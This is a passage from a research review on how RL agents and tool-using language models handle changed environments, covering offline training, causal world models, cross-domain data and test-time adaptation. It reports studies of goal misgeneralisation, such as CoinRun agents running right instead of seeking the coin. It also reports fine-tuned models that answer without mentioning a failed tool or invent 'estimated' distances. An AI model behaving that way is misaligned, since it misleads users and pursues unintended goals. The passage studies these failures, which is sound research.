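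The same paper tested agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop where they had to find products that matched written instructions. As the agents trained longer on human shopping sessions, they did much better on the training instructions but began to do worse on new ones.

These results apply to the methods available at the time. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trained agents inside a world model learned from logs, and they beat existing offline methods on new levels in all seven Procgen games tried. This suggests that some of the earlier weakness came from the methods rather than the logs. The reported advantage is over other offline methods, so it doesn't show that offline training has caught up with online training.

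### Tool-using language models

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to answer questions about places in Beijing by calling 12 simulated tools, such as one that returned a place's coordinates. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitating recorded solutions in which every call had worked. Another learned by reinforcement learning (RL), making its own calls and receiving a reward mainly for correct answers.

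They then froze both copies and changed the questions, the tools, the observations the tools returned, or all three by moving to a new domain. The table gives the share of 880 test questions that each copy answered correctly at the end of training. The rows for the forbidden tool and the replacement tool are averages over three tools, altered one at a time.

| What changed | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
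| Nothing | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Questions: irrelevant text added | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tools: name kept, but the description now forbids the old use | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Tools: required order of calls reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Observations: an error message names a replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Domain: medical registration instead of places | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The RL copy coped better with most changes, and the difference was largest when the copies had to react to feedback. The SFT copy often treated an error message as if the call had succeeded and carried on with its plan. Lv and colleagues suggest that it did so because every observation in its training data showed that the previous call had succeeded, so it never had to take the observations into account. The RL copy had made failed calls during training and received error codes for them.

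Practice didn't help with every change. Irrelevant text in the questions lowered the RL copy's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the SFT copy's by only 7. The RL copy had practised with failed calls but perhaps not with such questions. Both copies lost more than half their accuracy when Lv and colleagues reversed the order of the calls. The tools' documentation described the new order, but the models often followed the one from training. In causal terms, this change reversed arrows between the tools' inputs and outputs. The RL copy's accuracy didn't fall when a tool kept its place in the order but applied a different discount to ticket prices.

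The percentages understate the damage in the rows where only one tool changed, because they include questions that didn't need that tool. The results come from one small model and mostly from simulated tools, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems. But Lv and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of the experiment with a real driving-distance service.

Other test questions had become impossible to answer because a necessary tool had failed and had no replacement. The original model refused to answer 12.2% of these, but after SFT it refused only 0.2%. The SFT copy gave an answer without mentioning the failure. The RL copy usually detected that the tool was unavailable but often made up an answer anyway, such as an "estimated" distance of 10,000 metres. Every training question had an answer, so refusing had never been correct during training. Adding examples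 of refusal to the SFT data raised the refusal rate above 99%, which suggests that the model could learn to refuse but had lacked examples.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The RL copy interpreted the error message correctly but still did the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail when its environment changes: capability misgeneralisation, where it becomes incompetent, and goal misgeneralisation, where it stays competent but works towards something its designers did not intend.

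The best-known example comes from the platform game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which in training also got them the coin.

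The average reward can hide this, because a player running right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time. The normally trained agent did only 3.63% better, and the paper suggests that this could be because it had learned to avoid hazards. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake it for an agent that had learned to seek the coin and reached it more than half the time.

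Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R
p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible policies d that have no goal

Here η is the probability given to each goal or policy before seeing the path. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average and its reward is low. The result depends on which goals and policies are in the two sums. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward. Even when the test finds a goal, other goals may also fit the agent's behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, though further experiments suggested that their goal was to move right.

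This kind of failure can happen only if the agent learned skills that still work after the change, and if a substitute goal, or proxy, coincided with the reward in training but no longer does. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback. They tested this in a game much like KeyChest, where only opening chests gave a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

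*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if an agent plans with a wrong model of the reward, a more accurate model of the dynamics may only make it better at reaching the wrong goal. For example, a KeyChest agent's sparse causal model could have every arrow for movement, keys and chests right, but also a false arrow from keys to the reward. The agent would then plan efficient routes to keys it didn't need.

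### Why a high training score is not enough

A training score is an average over the situations the agent met in training. It therefore barely measures performance in situations that were rare or absent, where a frozen agent may lose its skill. The robot on the dry path had a perfect score whether or not it could climb out of a ditch. The score can also rise without any gain in robustness. Between steps 200 and 800 of SFT, the accuracy of Lv and colleagues' model rose from 65.6% to 82.3% when the tools were unchanged, but was about 51% at both steps when they forbade the old use of the distance tool.

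Agents with different goals also get the same score when those goals call for the same actions in training. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that aims for the coin and one that aims to move right earn the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the problem remains if the goals conflict only rarely. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs right hits it by accident in 55% of those. With a reward of 10 per coin, the agent averages 9.91 instead of 10. Training that only gets close to the best average reward can leave such an agent unchanged.

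A frozen agent doesn't always do worse. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the cheese appeared only around the top right corner during training, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using its location as a guide until the area where it could appear was quite large. So neither the score nor the share of unusual levels is enough to show which goal an agent has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict the goal from the agent's training history and its behaviour on familiar tasks, then checks the prediction by giving the agent a choice of two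 objects.

An agent's score in the changed environment can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Suppose two agents have the same training score, and each collects the coin in 60 of 100 levels where the coin has been moved. The first heads for the coin every time but dies on the way in 40 levels. The second reaches the end of all 100 levels and happens to touch the coin in 60. The first needs practice with obstacles, but the same practice would only help the second reach the end faster, without teaching it to seek the coin.

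## Which training methods reduce the drop before deployment?

A frozen agent can't learn from a change in its environment, so any protection against a drop in performance has to come from its training. Training can remove false causes from the agent's world model, make the agent cautious about actions it knows little about, expose it to many versions of the environment, or include some data from the new environment.

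### Removing false causes from a log

Suppose a car slows by 2 units for each unit of brake pressure, and the driver in the log always set the wipers to the same level as the brakes. The rules "2 × brakes" and "1.75 × brakes + 0.25 × wipers" both fit this log perfectly. But the second rule predicts too little slowing when the driver brakes with the wipers off, and it predicts that the wipers alone will slow the car.

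Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, analyse this problem for linear models. With one real cause and one false one, the false cause raises the limit on the prediction error by

Xmax × |λ| × (|γ| + 1)

where Xmax is the largest value of either variable, λ is the weight on the false cause, and γ is the ratio of the false cause to the real one in the log. In the example, λ is 0.25 and γ is 1. A closer correlation in the log leads to a larger λ. Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in a policy's estimated return, which rises with the share of the model's inputs that are false causes. Both results assume that the true graph is known.

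The FOCUS algorithm has to find the graph from the log. It tests statistically whether each current variable helps to predict each next-step variable once the other current variables are known. The test has to leave out the other next-step variables, because taking a shared effect into account can create a false connection. For example, if two unrelated faults can trigger the same alarm, then when the alarm has rung, the absence of one fault makes the other more likely.

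FOCUS then trains a world model with only the remaining arrows and passes it to MOPO, an offline method that lowers the predicted reward wherever its world model is uncertain. The two baselines are MOPO with an ordinary dense model and LNCM, a causal method designed for agents that can act during training.

In a simple driving game, FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible arrows correctly from a million samples. Its accuracy fell to 65% when the test also took the other next-step variables into account. LNCM classified only 52% correctly from ten million samples, little better than guessing.

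The table gives average returns on the driving game and a pendulum-balancing task. The random log comes from random actions, the medium log from one partly trained policy, and the replay log from the whole training history of that policy.

| Task and log | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, random | 68.1 | −30.3 | 9.9 |
| Driving, medium | −58.9 | −50.1 | −5.4 |
| Driving, replay | 86.2 | 46.2 | 11.4 |
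| Pendulum, random | 23.5 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 | 43.4 | 16.3 |

FOCUS had its smallest advantage over MOPO on the pendulum's replay log, where the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. This fits the theory, because false correlations are weaker in a varied log. But every method failed on the driving game's medium log, which was the least varied, so a causal method still needs some variety in its data.

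These experiments changed the log but not the environment. They show that FOCUS can cope with gaps in coverage, but they don't test it under an offline shift.

FOCUS also depends on the log containing the right variables. Suppose a log of KeyChest games leaves out the player's keys, and the player always switched the lamp on after picking one up. The lamp then helps predict whether a chest will open, so the test keeps a false arrow from the lamp to the chest. A planner using this model would switch the lamp on and walk to the chest without a key.

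### Separating the logging policy from the environment

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *BECAUSE*, distinguish two sources of misleading correlations. The policy that produced the log may have favoured certain actions in certain states, and the environment may have had hidden conditions that will differ in deployment. Their method, also called BECAUSE, writes the dynamics as

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′)

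Here φ turns the current state and action into a list of features, μ does the same for the next state, and M is a table of the connections between the two lists. A zero in M means there is no arrow between those two features.

BECAUSE uses independence tests to estimate M separately for each batch of data, because hidden conditions may vary between batches. It then combines the estimates into a weighted average:

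M̄ = average of [M × π(a | s, u)] / average of π(a | s, u)

where π(a | s, u) is the probability that the logging policy would take action a in state s under hidden conditions u. The weights are meant to correct for the habits of the logging policy. When BECAUSE plans, it also subtracts a score for unfamiliarity from the predicted reward, so it combines a causal graph with caution. It assumes that the graph stays the same in deployment.

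Lin and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In Lift, a robot arm picks up a block, and the test breaks a link between the block's colour and its position. In Unlock, an agent fetches a key to open a door, and the test moves the door and adds more doors. In Crash, the agent must stage a collision between a car and a pedestrian, and the test changes the number of pedestrians. These changes mainly affect the starting layout, so they suit a method that assumes a constant graph.

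The table gives success rates averaged over three logs of different quality.

| Task | BECAUSE, no change | BECAUSE, changed | MOPO, no change | MOPO, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 62.0% | 49.1% | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Unlock | 76.0% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 32.0% |
| Crash | 81.7% | 20.2% | 46.3% | 14.0% |
| All three | 73.3% | 43.0% | 53.4% | 28.1% |

BECAUSE did better than MOPO on every task, both with and without the change. It is less clear whether BECAUSE reduced the drop. It lost half as many percentage points as MOPO in Unlock, slightly more in Lift and nearly twice as many in Crash. Overall, it kept 59% of its original success rate, compared with 53% for MOPO.

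The success rate of a version of BECAUSE with every possible connection in M fell from 57.9% to 33.2%. It kept 57% of its original rate, almost the same share as the sparse version. The sparse graph therefore raised the success rate in both conditions but hardly changed the proportion lost. A version that planned optimistically fell from 64.4% to 32.4%, keeping only half, which suggests that cautious planning did more than the graph to limit the drop.

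A causal model doesn't always beat an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues' method, which tests one arrow at a time, scored 44.7% without the change and 24.9% with it, slightly below MOPO both times. But it was designed for agents that act during training, and Lin and colleagues used only its procedure for learning the model.

All these success rates may be somewhat too high, because Lin and colleagues report the best performance reached in each run. Someone deploying a frozen agent in an environment nobody has seen yet can't first test every version there and pick the best.

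### Rules for particular situations

BECAUSE combines its estimates into one graph, while fine-grained causal dynamics learning, introduced by Hwang and colleagues in 2024, uses local graphs. It sorts combinations of state and action into a small number of groups, each with its own graph, and learns the groups and graphs together. When billiard balls are rolling freely, for example, the graph for that group lets the model ignore a distant ball, even if the ball is in a position it never occupied in training.

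Hwang and colleagues report that the method was more robust than earlier models in tests on unfamiliar states and on correlations that mislead only in certain situations. BECAUSE's benchmark did not include the method. Like other models with local graphs, it can still choose the wrong graph in an unfamiliar situation.

An exact set of rules would avoid approximate groups. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, which tries to recover such rules from a game's memory. COMET first detects the objects in each picture and looks for the memory values that determine their properties. It might find, for instance, that the ball's vertical position is always one stored number minus 14. It then looks for a formula that updates this number, such as adding the ball's speed, and repeats the search for every new variable in the formula.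 Finally, a language model labels the variables.

Dillies and colleagues applied COMET to about 8,000 steps of human play in each of two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. They checked the rules it learned by changing values in memory and watching the screen. Most were right, but COMET got the opponent's speed in Pong wrong. The opponent follows the ball, so the two usually move at the same speed, and COMET concluded that the opponent's speed was the ball's speed because this formula was simpler than the real rule. Preferring simple models therefore doesn't always lead to the right causes. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed during the search to see whether the opponent's speed changes too.

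A trained Pong agent can rely on the same correlation, using the opponent's position to work out where the ball is, and then miss the ball when the opponent is hidden. COMET is meant to help prevent this, but Dillies and colleagues did not train an agent on its models, so there are no returns to compare. COMET also needs access to the game's memory, so it can't be used on a log from a real robot.

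### Caution about unfamiliar actions

Conservative training discourages the agent from taking actions that are rare or absent in the log. It doesn't need a causal graph or a world model. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions outside the log, IQL learns values only from actions in the log, and TD3+BC penalises the policy for moving away from the logged actions.

Penalizing uncertainty can also make an agent reject good actions because they are unfamiliar. Suppose a KeyChest player knows a route worth 6, and its world model predicts that an untried shortcut is worth 8. An uncertainty penalty of 3 lowers the shortcut's value to 5, so the player takes the known route and loses 2 if the prediction was right. If the shortcut is worth either 8 or nothing, this caution improves the average result only when the chance of nothing is above 25%.

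In BECAUSE's tests, the cautious version did better than the optimistic one even when the environment stayed the same (73.3% against 64.4%), because a log has gaps whether or not the environment changes. But relying too much on the log limits what an agent can learn. TD3+BC had learned so little that it fell only from 17.5% to 14.6% in the same tests, one of the smallest drops.

Penalizing actions that rarely or never appear in the log also doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious about changes in its environment. If food in KeyChest becomes less effective, eating is still a familiar action because the log contains thousands of meals. The penalty won't lower the value of a plan that relies on eating, even though the effect of eating has changed.

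### Varying the simulator

Varying the strength of food between simulated episodes can prepare an agent for weaker food. Dynamics randomisation does this with properties such as mass, friction and motor strength, training one policy on all the versions so that it cannot rely on a single value for any property.

If the agent can't tell which version it is in, it has to compromise. Suppose the KeyChest player again chooses between a distant chest, worth 10 with normal food and 0 with weak food, and staying near the food, which earns 6 either way. If half the training episodes have weak food, the distant chest averages 5, so the agent learns to stay near the food. This protects it against weak food but loses 4 per episode if the food never weakens. If only 10% of episodes have weak food, the distant chest averages 9, so the agent learns to go there even though it trained with both kinds of food.

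A little variation in training can be enough when the robust behaviour doesn't reduce performance in the unvaried environments. This may be why moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped Langosco and colleagues' agents so much, since an agent that aims for the coin also does well in levels where the coin stays at the end.

Randomisation covers only changes that someone thought to include. Training with food of every strength won't prepare the player for a broken button or a thief who steals keys. Wider ranges cover more possibilities but usually require a larger compromise. A causal model could help designers choose what to vary, since it has a separate mechanism for each rule. For example, they could edit COMET's explicit formulas one at a time to create new versions of a game. But none of the causal methods above has been compared with dynamics randomisation on a shared benchmark, so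 it is unclear which would protect an agent better.

### Adding a little data from the new environment

Sometimes the change is known before deployment and a small log from the new environment is available. A company might have years of data from an old robot and a few days from its replacement. Combining the two logs teaches the agent a mixture of both robots' dynamics. Two earlier methods, IGDF and OTDF, instead keep only the old records that are most similar to the new robot's.

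*Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that data from a similar robot can still be useless. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, each method received two sets of old data, one of random actions by a robot with the same body as the new one and one of expert actions by a robot with a larger head. IGDF selected only random actions and scored 39. The paper's own method, DVDF, selected some of both and scored 67.

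DVDF gives each old record the score

g = λh + (1 − λ)A

where h measures how well the record fits the new dynamics, and A measures how much better the action was than the usual choice in that state, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The experiments used λ = 0.7 and kept the better half of each batch. Suppose a random action has h = 0.9 and A = 0.1, and an expert action has h = 0.7 and A = 0.9. The random action scores 0.66 and the expert one 0.76, so DVDF prefers the expert action although it fits the new dynamics less well.

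DROCO, from Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, keeps the old records but values them cautiously. It trains several models on the new data and asks each one where an old action would lead in the new environment. The value it then learns from is

r + γ[V(s′) − β(V(s′) − lowest V(s′i))]

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, V(s′) is the value of the next state in the old record, and the s′i are the models' predictions. If the recorded state is worth 10 and the worst prediction is worth 4, DROCO uses 4 when β is 1 and 7 when β is 0.5. For records from the new environment it uses the recorded state as it is.

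This caution is also meant to protect the agent if the environment changes again after deployment. Qiao and colleagues prove that the agent's return won't fall below the agent's cautious estimate of it if the later change is small enough. The proof assumes that the set of possible next states covers everything that could happen in the new environment, but they acknowledge that a few model predictions can't guarantee this.

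Both papers tested their methods on four simulated robots after reducing the range of some joints. They list identical scores for the older methods, so their results are probably comparable. The table gives the average over the 16 tests they share, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CQL on both logs combined | 49.4 |
| IQL on both logs combined | 57.8 |
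| IGDF | 60.3 |
| OTDF | 60.6 |
| DROCO | 69.1 |
| DVDF added to IGDF | 70.7 |

DROCO and DVDF clearly improved on the older methods, but their scores are too close to rank one above the other. CQL's low score shows that avoiding unfamiliar actions is not enough when many records follow the wrong dynamics. DVDF helped most when the old data included expert behaviour, but with random data from the hopping robot, it lowered IGDF's score from 13.0 to 3.3.

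DROCO's advantage is easier to see when the environment changes a second time. In one test on a running cheetah, DROCO scored 67.4 before the second change and OTDF scored 79.6. After a mild further change to the joints, DROCO fell to 54.4, while OTDF lost more than half its score and ended below 40. DROCO therefore went from about 12 points behind OTDF to more than 14 ahead. Qiao and colleagues attribute DROCO's weaker results to this trade-off, though the two methods also differ in other ways. DROCO was less robust to a kind of change missing from its old data. A mild change to the cheetah's body reduced its score by 42%, compared with 19% for the change to the joints.

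Selective transition correction, a method from 2026, edits old records to fit the new dynamics. Suppose the new robot's motors are half as strong, and an old record shows that a command of 0.4 moved a leg by 10 degrees. The corrected record would show a command of 0.8 for the same movement. The method keeps a correction only if it fits a model trained on the new data better than the original record does. It can therefore use records that a filter would throw away, but if there is little new data, the model may be poor and lead to poor corrections.

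All three methods need data from the new environment, so they can't prepare an agent for a change nobody expects. DROCO also requires tuning β, whose best value was 0.1 for one robot and 1 for another. Finding that value may require trials in the new environment. The main tests of DROCO and DVDF changed the robots' joints and bodies, so they don't show how well either method handles a change in gravity or friction.

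Neither paper included a causal method among its baselines. Comparing their scores with BECAUSE's would be misleading, because BECAUSE was tested on different changes and without data from the new environment. A fair test would give every method the same log from the old environment and the same small log from the new one, and include a version of BECAUSE that can use both.

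## Can a deployed agent adapt without full retraining?

A deployed agent can adjust to a change in two ways that take far less computation than retraining. It can make small updates to its parameters while it works, or it can keep its parameters fixed and use a record of recent events to decide what to do next.

### One gradient step between plans

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) lets a world model keep learning during use. The model is a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). Like CauseOccam, it has an encoder that turns pictures into features and a predictor for the next features. The user gives the agent a picture of the goal, and the agent looks for actions that should bring the features close to those of the picture.

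The agent plans several moves ahead but carries out only the first part of the plan. It then compares the features it predicted with those of the new picture, takes one gradient step to reduce the difference, and plans again. The loss is

loss = average of ‖f(zi, ai) − zi+1‖²

where zi stands for the features of picture i, ai for the action and f for the predictor. The average covers the five most recent transitions. By default, the step changes only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. In timing tests, it added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan. The agent discards all its updates when the episode ends.

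Suppose a much simpler model predicts that the distance a cart moves is w times the force of a push. Training gave w = 1, but the cart is now heavier and moves only half as far, so the correct value is 0.5. After a push of 2, the model predicted a movement of 2 and the cart moved 1. A gradient step of size 0.05 on the squared error lowers w to 0.8, and another push of 2 lowers it to 0.68. This is still too high, but the agent will now plan a harder push to move the cart the same distance.

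This needs no reward because each prediction can be checked against the next picture. The picture is also more informative than a reward, since it shows how the prediction was wrong. But the agent can't discover that its task has changed. If KeyChest's chests became worthless, the player would still move and unlock things exactly as predicted, so the loss would give the agent no reason to stop opening them.

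Wang and colleagues tested changes to the dynamics and layout of a maze. The clearest figures for changes in appearance come from *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026), which reran AdaJEPA on a task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Task and change | Frozen model | AdaJEPA |
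|---|---|---|
| Maze, no change | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Maze, a fifth of the mass | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Maze, 20 times the damping | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Maze, new layouts | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| Block, no change | 68.4% | 83.2% |
| Block, blurred pictures | 49.0% | 69.8% |
| Block, average of seven picture faults | 47.8% | 60.7% |
| Block, pusher turned red | 53.6% | 77.6% |
| Block, new shapes | 34.7% | 55.5% |

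Adapting to new dynamics helped only slightly, and the gains were close to the variation between runs. The frozen model had lost little performance, perhaps because it receives the last three frames as input and can infer from them how the agent now moves. In new layouts, updating the first layer of the predictor instead of the last raised success to 70.7%, so which parameters are updated can matter more than whether the model adapts.

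The gains on the block task are much larger, but they are weaker evidence of recovery than their size suggests. AdaJEPA gained 14.8 percentage points with normal pictures and 12.9 with faulty ones. The faults lowered the frozen model's success rate by about 21 points and AdaJEPA's by about 22, so AdaJEPA mostly improved an already imperfect model without making it less sensitive to the change. It also gained nothing overall when the block or the fixed marker turned red. Average success was about 30% for the frozen model and 28% for AdaJEPA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on colour to tell these two objects apart.

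### Keeping the updates

AdaJEPA starts every episode with its original parameters, so the model of the heavy cart would go back to w = 1 each time. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead carries the predictor and all stored experience over from one episode to the next. Its agent never updates the encoder, so the features can't all become the same. CauseOccam's error limits also guard against this.

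JEPA-TTT also plans without a goal picture. Before deployment, a small network learns to estimate the task score from the features, and the planner searches for actions with high estimated scores. The agent therefore needs no rewards after the change, although it needed scores beforehand.

The tests covered eight changes in dynamics, two in each of four simulated tasks. One change rotated every movement command by 90 degrees. Another made a robot arm's commands arrive a step late and on the wrong axes. Each agent had 500 episodes to adapt, and scores could range from 0 to 1.

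The frozen model averaged 0.267. A version of AdaJEPA without goal pictures averaged 0.297, and an agent that retrained its policy with PPO on real rewards reached 0.307. JEPA-TTT reached 0.678, about what the frozen model had scored before the changes. The JEPA-TTT score is the best of ten checks during the 500 episodes, so it slightly overstates performance. In a more controlled comparison, two agents made the same number of updates, but one was reset after each episode. The agent that kept its updates reached 0.729, and the one that was reset reached 0.289.

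The reset hurt performance so much because episodes were short. In three of the four tasks, the agent could make only about ten plans per episode, too few to learn that all the controls had moved. AdaJEPA's approach suits changes that need a small correction or that differ from one episode to the next.

JEPA-TTT has no change detector, so it keeps training even when nothing has changed. In a control experiment with the original dynamics, the extra training raised the score on the block task from 0.27 to 0.36 but lowered it on an arm-reaching task from nearly 1.00 to 0.95. Zhang, Ye and colleagues studied only single, permanent changes and did not measure forgetting.

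### Better predictions, worse plans

An agent that learns only from its own actions can become very accurate at predicting the results of a bad plan. Suppose a KeyChest player's model wrongly predicts that a short passage to the food is blocked. The player takes the long way round, and every step matches the model's predictions. More updates improve the model's predictions about the long route, but the player never finds out that the passage is open.

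Mete and colleagues therefore add a second term to AdaJEPA's loss:

loss = prediction error + α × average cost of the plans considered

The program scores each plan by how far from the goal the model predicts the agent will be along the way. The gradient step lowers this predicted distance by changing the model while leaving the plans as they are, so the predictions for these plans become more optimistic. If the optimism is justified, the agent reaches the goal. Otherwise, the attempt produces a transition that contradicts the model, and the prediction error corrects it. The program adjusts α so that optimism has no influence at first and about as much influence as the prediction error by the end of the episode.

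Over eight sets of changes, this method, OpTTA, raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model when it updated only the predictor, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA. OpTTA did not consistently predict the results of its own actions better than AdaJEPA, which is good evidence that its advantage came from something other than accuracy on familiar actions. In two tests with the sign of the second term reversed, the agent did worse than AdaJEPA.

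Some of the difference between AdaJEPA and OpTTA depends on AdaJEPA's settings. On the block task with darkened images, AdaJEPA's success rate rose from 44.7% to 68.7% when it updated the first part of the predictor instead of the last. OpTTA stayed above 72% whichever part it updated. Neither method helped in a two-room task with corrupted images, where the frozen model succeeded 61.0% of the time, AdaJEPA 57.6% and OpTTA 57.2%. Mete and colleagues don't know why. All these tests were simulated, and a hopeful attempt is riskier when a failure can damage a real robot.

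### Correcting a robot's commands

Sometimes an agent's plan is still right and only its execution fails. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for robot policies that turn pictures and instructions into short sequences of commands. It leaves the policy frozen and learns how the robot now responds to commands, assuming that only the causal mechanism from commands to motion has changed.

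After each sequence, a model trained on the original robot calculates which commands would have produced the observed motion. If the policy sent a command of 1 and the arm moved half as far as it should, the answer is 0.5. RoboAda then compares three hypotheses for each direction of movement:

observed = sent
observed = a × sent + b
observed = a × sent + b(state)

The first hypothesis is that nothing has changed. The second is that the response is weaker or offset, and the third is that the effect depends on the situation, such as a heavy load that matters only after the robot has picked it up. RoboAda gives a hypothesis more weight only for predicting new results before it has been fitted to them, so a flexible hypothesis can't gain weight by fitting noise.

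RoboAda then picks the command with the smallest expected error. Like Nguyen and Huynh's agent, it makes a smaller correction when its estimate of the arm's weakness is less certain.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested five policies in simulation under eleven changes, such as weak joints, delayed commands and hidden loads. Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. They also gave other methods' update rules the same information about the robot's motion. The table gives results for one of the five policies, Cosmos Policy. GrBAL is an older method that prepares a model to learn from a single gradient step.

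| Update rule | Changed robot | Unchanged robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| AdaJEPA | 39.8% | 93.8% |
| JEPA-TTT | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| GrBAL | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

All three gradient methods made an unchanged robot perform worse. They don't estimate how reliable an update is, so they also learn from noise. These are new versions built to correct commands, so the results don't show how the original planning systems would have done. But a test of RoboAda also suggests that learning from noise is a problem. With random noise added to the commands, the frozen policy succeeded 58.9% of the time. Using only the most flexible of the three hypotheses lowered this to 31.2%, while weighing all three raised it to 62.8%.

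RoboAda needs no data from the changed robot, but it first had to learn how cautiously to adapt. It was trained on recordings of the original robot combined with invented changes, including weaker responses and offsets like some of those in the tests. It also can't correct a bad plan. If the goal object has moved and the policy still reaches for the old place, RoboAda can only make the arm reach that place more accurately.

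### From small updates to memory

SCOUT, the system in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), updates even less than AdaJEPA does. It freezes every network and adjusts only one short list of numbers, much as SPARTAN fits a token to a new environment. The list represents a belief about something the robot can't see, such as where the weight lies in an uneven bar. A dynamics model and the policy both take it as input. When the bar tilts unexpectedly, gradient steps change the belief until the dynamics model would have predicted the tilt, and the policy then chooses a different grip.

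Accurate predictions don't guarantee a good grip, so SCOUT trains on the whole procedure. It updates the belief from earlier attempts, some of them deliberate failures, and then adjusts the networks so that the policy does well with the updated belief. On five simulated tasks, SCOUT needed fewer attempts than the other methods tested. One of those methods took a record of earlier attempts as input and made no gradient steps. It did better than the same policy without the record, but SCOUT did better still by using prediction errors from earlier attempts to correct an explicit belief.

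### When a tool silently stops working

Language-model agents usually adapt by using such a record of earlier messages and tool results. The agents that Lv and colleagues tested lost accuracy when tools changed, even though they received new descriptions or error messages for most of the changes. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studies an unannounced change.

The test adapts a psychological experiment in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handles 90 scheduling requests, choosing from three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group is reliable at a time. The first group is reliable for 15 requests and the second for the next 25. The run then splits into three versions, in which the second group stays reliable, the first becomes reliable again, or the third becomes reliable. The tools' descriptions never change,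 so the agent has to learn which group is reliable from its successes and failures.

Ye ran four models 16 times each in Hermes Agent, an open-source program that gives language models tools and instructions. The table gives the share of requests completed in the 25 turns after the split.

| Model | Second group still works | First group works again | Third group works |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
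| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

All four models did worst when they had to switch to a group that had never worked before. If unreliable tools always fail, an agent that tried one group per request and moved on after each failure would fail at most two of 25 requests and complete at least 92%. None of the models reached 92% with the third group.

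gpt-5.5 came closest, but mostly by calling several groups for the same request. Only 25% of its calls to the three groups went to the reliable one after the switch to the third group. The test counts a request as complete if the agent also tries unreliable tools, so this was a sensible way to get the work done. It would be a poor one if each call cost money or took a long time. The other three models more often settled into a routine, and kept to it even when it left out the only group that worked.

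Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The score in the next table is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each shift, so an agent that sends half its calls there after each of two shifts scores 0.25.

| Model | Usual instructions | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
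| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The first two models could evidently identify the reliable group from successes and failures alone, but they seldom acted on that information until they were told how. The same instruction made little difference to the other two. These results come from simulated tools and only a few models, with eight runs each for the added instruction. The general pattern also appeared in a second agent program, but newer models may behave differently.

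### Holding a correct model and using it

ScrambleToolBench, another test from 2026, points to a similar failure. Its agents searched exhaustively even though their own notes already showed the next step. At least for that step, such an agent needs to check its notes before acting, not collect more observations or build a more accurate model of its environment.

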